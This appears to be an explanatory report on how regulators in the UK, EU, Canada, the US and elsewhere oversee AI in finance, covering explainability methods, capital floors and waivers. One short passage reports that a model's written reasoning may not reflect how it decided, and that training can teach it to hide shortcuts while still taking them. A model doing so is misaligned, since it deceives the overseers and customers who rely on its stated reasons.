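The UK began designating technology companies as critical to its financial system on 13 July 2026, starting with four from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. The Treasury chooses the providers, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them jointly. The regulators can gather information from the companies and make and enforce rules for them, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The companies must also submit annual self-assessments, according to the law firm Linklaters' note *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026).

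All four are on the list as providers of cloud and other technology services. OpenAI and Meta, two of the companies in the count of foundation models, are not on it. Breeden had confirmed in April that an AI provider could qualify if its failure would threaten financial stability, and the Treasury may add companies over time.

Direct oversight would solve only part of the provider problem. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) limits oversight to the resilience of the services that providers supply to UK financial firms. A regulator can ask Microsoft how it would restore a failed service, but the regime does not cover whether a model running on that service treats loan applicants fairly or whether its refusals can be explained. Financial firms remain responsible for their own arrangements with providers.

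Shared models can also cause trouble even when they work perfectly, because many firms relying on similar models and data may all sell the same assets or cut lending at the same time. Crisanto and colleagues list this herding among the risks to financial stability. According to Breeden, the Bank of England is working with foreign counterparts to simulate when trading agents might behave this way.

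### Jurisdictions that wrote rules for AI

The EU AI Act goes further than either oversight regime because it gives the provider of a high-risk AI system duties for the system itself. These cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, accuracy and cyber security, among other things. The organisation that uses the system has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions. This is close to the shared responsibility that technology companies had proposed, but it is binding. Besides credit scoring, the high-risk uses include assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance.

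The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, an EU bank's credit model is subject mainly to the same kinds of financial, consumer and data protection rules that Crisanto and colleagues thought already addressed most of the issues AI raises.

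Qatar's rules for finance also cover firms that buy AI or outsource work that depends on it. In the US, New York's financial regulator issued guidelines in 2024 that bar insurers from using AI in underwriting or pricing unless they can show that it does not discriminate unfairly or unlawfully. The guidelines set out steps and numerical measures for showing this. Insurers must produce this evidence before anyone complains, which partly fills the gap on fairness that Prenio and Yong identified. But an insurer with an older pricing method might not have to produce the same evidence.

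In November 2025 Singapore's monetary authority consulted on guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, according to The Global City's *AI in financial services* (2026). The proposal covers oversight, policies and procedures, controls over an AI system's life, and the skills and capacity a firm needs. Of the approaches compared here, it is the closest to what Crisanto and colleagues recommended, because it sets out what supervisors expect in several of their six areas without creating a separate set of binding AI rules.

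### Objections from industry and Parliament

The Global City report comes from the International Regulatory Strategy Group, a financial industry body in London. It argues that existing regulation already deals effectively with the risks, and that new rules should fill clearly identified gaps instead of repeating technology-neutral rules. Detailed rules may also be out of date before officials finish writing them. The costs of complying can also spread across borders. The EU AI Act can apply to a US bank that uses AI to lend to EU residents. Because running a different version of a system in each country is impractical, firms end up applying the Act's requirements everywhere.

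The argument about duplication is convincing for tasks that banks already have to do, such as validation and record-keeping. It is weaker where existing rules have gaps, such as when neither the bank nor the provider can explain a refusal. The group's statement that AI "does not introduce fundamentally new risks" repeats almost word for word a statement in the abstract Crisanto and colleagues published a year earlier, so it adds little independent support. The group is also wary of new guidance as well as new regulation, whereas Crisanto and colleagues thought guidance might be needed in several areas.

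The House of Commons Treasury Committee took the opposite view in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), accusing the UK authorities of a risky "wait and see" approach. The committee wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause. It also wanted the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud providers under direct oversight by the end of 2026, and asked why the Treasury had been so slow to use its existing powers.

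According to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026), the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank rejected the criticism and replied that existing frameworks already apply to AI. Breeden pointed to the Bank's 2023 principles on model risk, which are technology-neutral but were written with AI models in mind. She agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were useful, and said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests.

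Both of the committee's demands are compatible with technology-neutral regulation. Supervisors can run a stress test under existing powers, and the law on critical providers does not depend on whether a company sells AI. The committee's strongest argument is about delay, and the July designations met only the part of its second demand that concerned cloud services.

Delay matters more if firms start using AI quickly. In April 2026, Breeden wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that threatened the financial system, but the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets, where an agent could move money before anyone reviewed its decision.

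## 2025: adapting model rules to AI that cannot be fully explained

In 2021, Prenio and Yong treated explainability as a precondition for finding any other problem with a model. By September 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had concluded that supervisors should sometimes let a bank use a model that it cannot fully explain but that predicts better than the models it can explain, with limits and safeguards.

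### A requirement the guidelines seldom name

Only a couple of the national guidelines they reviewed mention explainability, but most of the work called for across the guidelines depends on it. Directors need to understand models well enough to challenge them, and validators need to judge whether a model's logic is sound. Under the US guidance then in force, staff who used a model were expected to be able to question its assumptions when the results made no sense. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants firms to check whether changed conditions have undermined those assumptions. All of this is hard to do when the model is a neural network.

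The capital rules are stricter. In 2001, while preparing to let banks use their own credit models, the Basel Committee warned that a "black box" the bank's staff did not understand would give no confidence in the estimates. Banks must also show that their results are "plausible and intuitive". Dutch supervisors pointed out in 2024 that an AI model can fail this test and still estimate credit losses better than a traditional one. At least one bank, Intesa Sanpaolo in Italy, has used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk.

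Firms also have to rate how risky each model is, and a higher rating brings more frequent and intensive checks. Complexity raises the rating, and the UK guidelines count a lack of explainability as part of complexity. Firms will therefore have to show the most understanding of black-box models that decide on loans, and may have to show much less for a points score that anyone can read. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this somewhat ironic, because explainability matters most for the models that lack it. The rating system is still sensible, since opaque models need more checking, but extra effort won't help a bank comply if its model cannot be explained in the way the rules assume.

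The guidelines also contain little about customers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want them to cover telling customers that AI is involved, explaining simply how it contributed to a decision, and providing a way to complain.

### Explaining one refusal

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish explainability from interpretability, the extent to which a person can follow a model's inner workings. A decision tree is interpretable because a person can follow its if-then rules to the result. For a black box, a bank can only use techniques that analyse the model's behaviour after it has produced an output.

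Suppose, for simplicity, that a bank's model predicts an applicant's chance of default from only two facts: their debt and their number of missed payments. The bank refuses applicants whose predicted chance is above 15%. The average applicant's predicted chance is 8%. For one applicant with €22,000 of debt and two missed payments, the model predicts 20%.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the prediction's 12-point difference from the average between the two facts. Given only the debt, the model would predict 14%, and given only the missed payments, 12%. The debt adds 6 points when SHAP counts it first and 8 when it counts it second, an average of 7. The missed payments add 4 or 6 points, an average of 5. With hundreds of facts there are too many orders to try, so the software estimates the averages.

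LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) creates slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them through the model and fits a simpler model to the results. It might show that each extra €1,000 of debt adds about one percentage point to the prediction for people similar to this applicant, but that figure could be wrong for someone with much smaller debts.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Here the bank could tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if the debt had been €17,000. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think this may suit ordinary customers better than a technical breakdown. They cite research suggesting that people can understand at most about seven rules at once, a number that a sophisticated model easily exceeds.

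They also list five limits of these techniques, each of which could affect the refused applicant:

| Limit | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The bank blames the debt, but the model relied mainly on something else |
| Instability | An almost identical applicant gets a completely different reason |
| Failure to generalise | The explanation fits the bank's sample but not its wider pool of customers |
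| No ground truth | SHAP points to the debt and another technique to the missed payments, and no accepted measure shows which is right |
| Misleading interpretations | The explanation sounds convincing, so nobody notices that it is wrong |

These limits have legal consequences for US banks, which must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. A bank might naturally take those reasons from SHAP's ranking, and if the ranking is inaccurate, its letter would give the wrong ones. A bank could also use explanations to deceive its supervisor, who usually has to rely on the ones the bank produces. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed in 2020 that black-box models can be manipulated to give misleading explanations.

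Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that firms may need several techniques for explaining AI models, because directors, customers and supervisors need different kinds of explanation. Using several could also show where their results conflict, though results that agree can still be wrong.

### Why large language models are harder

Large language models, the generative models behind chatbots, make all of this harder. They have billions of parameters and pick each fragment of text at random from the likely options, so explaining one decision on a loan application may reveal little about the next.

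Developers often keep a model's training data and methods secret. Even when they publish its parameters, outsiders struggle to predict how it will behave. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have partly traced the steps that one of them takes between a prompt and its response. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this a "glimpse" into the model, which is far less than a validator would need.

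Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer that looks like the explanation a bank needs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that this text does not necessarily reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

Training can widen this gap. If developers penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, it can learn to stop mentioning them while still taking them.

A bank therefore shouldn't copy a model's stated reason into a refusal letter without checking it. If the stated reason is the applicant's debt, for example, the bank can change the debt figure, run the model many times and see whether the decisions change as expected.

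### Models the bank did not build

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside providers. Some jurisdictions require firms to hire independent experts to validate their models, but a provider may refuse to tell those experts how its model works or was trained.

National guidelines differ on what a bank should do in that case. The US guidance of 2011 let banks adjust their validation and rely more on sensitivity analysis (varying the inputs to see how the output changes) and on comparison with other models. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that validation may have to rely on the best information available. Under the UAE central bank's standards, a firm that does not fully understand an outside model must not consider it fit for purpose.

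Read literally, the UAE rule would exclude every large language model, since even their developers don't fully understand them. The Japanese approach is workable, but it gives providers little reason to disclose more. The US method needs no access to the provider's code and would catch a model whose output changes absurdly after a small change in income, but it can miss faults that appear only with inputs nobody tested.

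Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do not choose among the three. They note that the EU's code of practice for AI developers eases the problem somewhat, with a form that sets out what providers should disclose about their models.

### Waivers for models that perform better

The paper's main proposal is to match the required explanation to the model's use. A chart in the paper, which Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* presents as a table, compares how complex a model is with how much explanation its use needs. Summarising documents takes a highly complex model but needs little explanation, while financial forecasting takes a simple model but needs a lot. Lending and insurance underwriting are the difficult case because they involve highly complex models and need a lot of explanation.

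Customer support chatbots rate low to medium on both, but that rating does not suit a chatbot that grants loans, like the DBS chatbot. A supervisor would have to rate a chatbot by the decisions it makes, whatever the firm calls it.

Firms would set a standard of explainability for each use and document how their models meet it. Developers who chose a complex model over a simpler one might have to justify the choice by testing both in a variety of scenarios with very different inputs. If the complex model still fell short of the standard, supervisors could grant a waiver on these conditions:

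- The model performs "unambiguously and significantly" better than simpler ones.
- Its explainability gap is limited, taking into account how risky the use is.
- The bank adds sufficient safeguards.

The safeguards could include frequent tests, some run by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable, repeatable results. People would oversee the model, the bank would control its data more tightly, and an automatic "circuit breaker" would stop the model in extreme or unexpected conditions. For uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly once it found a flaw. In practice, the bank would need a fallback, such as the old points score, and staff who still knew how to use it.

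The condition on the size of the gap is the hardest to apply. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted metric shows whether an explanation is correct or complete, so a supervisor has no obvious way to measure how far a model falls short. Human oversight is also limited, because a loan officer who cannot see why the model refused someone has little basis for overruling it.

A US bank with a waiver from a supervisor's model guidelines would still have a statutory duty to give reasons for refusing credit. Waivers may therefore be more useful for models that are not used to make decisions the bank must justify to customers, such as those that estimate losses across a whole portfolio.

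The case for waivers also assumes that complex models predict better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that complex models may not always be more accurate than interpretable ones, citing a 2023 report by Canada's financial supervisor and the Global Risk Institute. Other works in their bibliography support this view. In a 2025 paper, Alonso-Robisco and colleagues propose constraining a credit model's internal logic during training to improve both its predictions and its interpretability. The title of Rudin's 2019 article urges people to "stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions" and to use interpretable ones instead.

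The contrary view deserves attention because a bank has nothing to gain from a waiver if a simple model does as well. Whether it does probably depends on the use. A loan application contains a fairly short list of facts, and a simple model may capture most of the useful information in them, but a points score can't summarise a contract. Supervisors wouldn't have to settle the general question under the proposed waiver, since each bank would have to prove its own case. But a bank that wants approval for a complex model has little incentive to build a strong simple model to compare it with, so the comparison is only convincing if someone independent builds or checks the simple model.

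### Capital models and the output floor

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call models used for regulatory purposes "trickier". Banning complex AI in these models would be simple but would discourage banks from developing models that might measure risk well. As a compromise, supervisors could allow complex AI only for certain types of risk and loan, or apply a stricter output floor.

An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. Under Basel III, the capital standards agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the amount calculated under the standard rules, once the floor is fully phased in. The paper gives no figure for the stricter floor, so the 85% below is invented. The example bank's only assets are €1 billion of loans, which have a risk weight of 75% under the standard rules and an average of 40% under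 the bank's AI model.

| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rulebook | €750 million | €60 million |
| AI model without a floor | €400 million | €32 million |
| AI model with the 72.5% floor | €543.75 million | €43.5 million |
| AI model with an 85% floor | €637.5 million | €51 million |

If the model underestimates risk and the right average weight is 60%, the bank needs €48 million. It would be €4.5 million short under the Basel floor but have €3 million to spare under the stricter one. If the model is right, the stricter floor makes the bank hold €19 million more than the model requires.

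Unlike a waiver, a floor works even if nobody understands the model, but it weakens the incentive that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want to preserve. In this example, the bank would hold €51 million whether its model produced an average weight of 40% or 60%, so a more accurate estimate in that range would not reduce the capital it must hold. A stricter floor for AI models would also need a separate calculation for the loans they cover, because Basel III applies its floor to a bank's total risk-weighted assets.

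### Where the proposals stop being technology-neutral

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that guidelines on model risk "do not need to be technology-specific", but that authorities need to update them regularly to deal with newer technologies. Most of their own proposals are not specific to AI. A rule that firms must justify complexity, or be able to shut a model down, can apply to any model. They describe the waiver as one for AI models, but a supervisor could offer it for any model that is hard to explain.

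However, they want the output floor to be stricter for complex AI than for "more traditional internal models". A bank using AI could therefore need more capital than a bank whose traditional model produced the same risk weights with the same accuracy. This would be a binding AI-specific rule, which would bring back the problem of defining AI and give banks a reason to describe borderline models as ordinary statistics. A supervisor could avoid this by applying the stricter floor to any capital model that fails the explainability standard, whatever its technology.

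### Canada and the United States revise their guidelines

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had reviewed six national documents. Within eight months, authorities had replaced or withdrawn three of them.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final *Guideline E-23* on 11 September 2025, according to the law firm Blakes. That was three days after the FSI paper came out, and OSFI had been consulting on a draft since 2023, so the paper can't have prompted it. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. It applies to all their models but requires full checks only for those that carry more than negligible risk. Firms must set explainability requirements, which can vary with a model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers.

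OSFI also lets firms approve a model with known weaknesses if they compensate for them or can justify using the model anyway. This provision resembles the proposed waiver but is looser, since the model need not outperform simpler ones. It is also technology-neutral. In its replies to comments, OSFI wrote that its principles "do not vary based on the algorithmic approach", even for generative AI.

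Firms had asked OSFI what to do when suppliers would not share documentation. OSFI made no allowance for such cases, so each firm must still make sure it gets adequate documents. OSFI also left firms to decide when a self-learning model has changed materially. Prenio and Yong had raised that question in 2021 but did not set a threshold.

AI agents will be a hard test of this uniform approach. OSFI's *FIFAI II*, a report on a workshop it co-hosted in October 2025, calls retracing an agent's decisions "virtually impossible".

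The US agencies, by contrast, left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance. For the models it does cover, the Federal Reserve suggests interpretability measures or comparison with other models where it is impractical to assess a model's theory. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it takes precautions such as limiting the model's use. The agencies expect banks to understand the design of models they buy and monitor the results, even if suppliers withhold code and data.

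Banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for not following the guidance, but the agencies can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Each bank has to use its own risk management practices to determine suitable controls for generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

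The Canadian guideline is closer to what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommended, because it applies the general rules to the models that are hardest to explain, whereas the US guidance excludes them.

### Yong's later papers

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues end by warning that supervisors will have to train their own staff to understand the explanations firms submit, which is "no trivial task". Yong took up this kind of training in his next paper, *Smart supervision*, published in November 2025 with Crisanto, Prenio and Johannes Ehrentraud of the FSI. Drawing on a survey of financial authorities, they explain how a supervisor can identify gaps in its staff's technology skills, fill them and check whether the training worked. According to a summary by Starling Insights, they also want authorities to foster a culture friendly to innovation.

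In February 2026 Yong, Carlos Lopez Moreira and Jordan Iilonga Simon followed with *The next generation of insurance supervision*, based on a survey of 23 insurance supervisors in advanced and emerging economies. It covers how supervisors can secure and allocate the staff, money and technology they need as their responsibilities grow. Both papers concern supervisors' capacity, whereas the three earlier ones were about the rules for firms.
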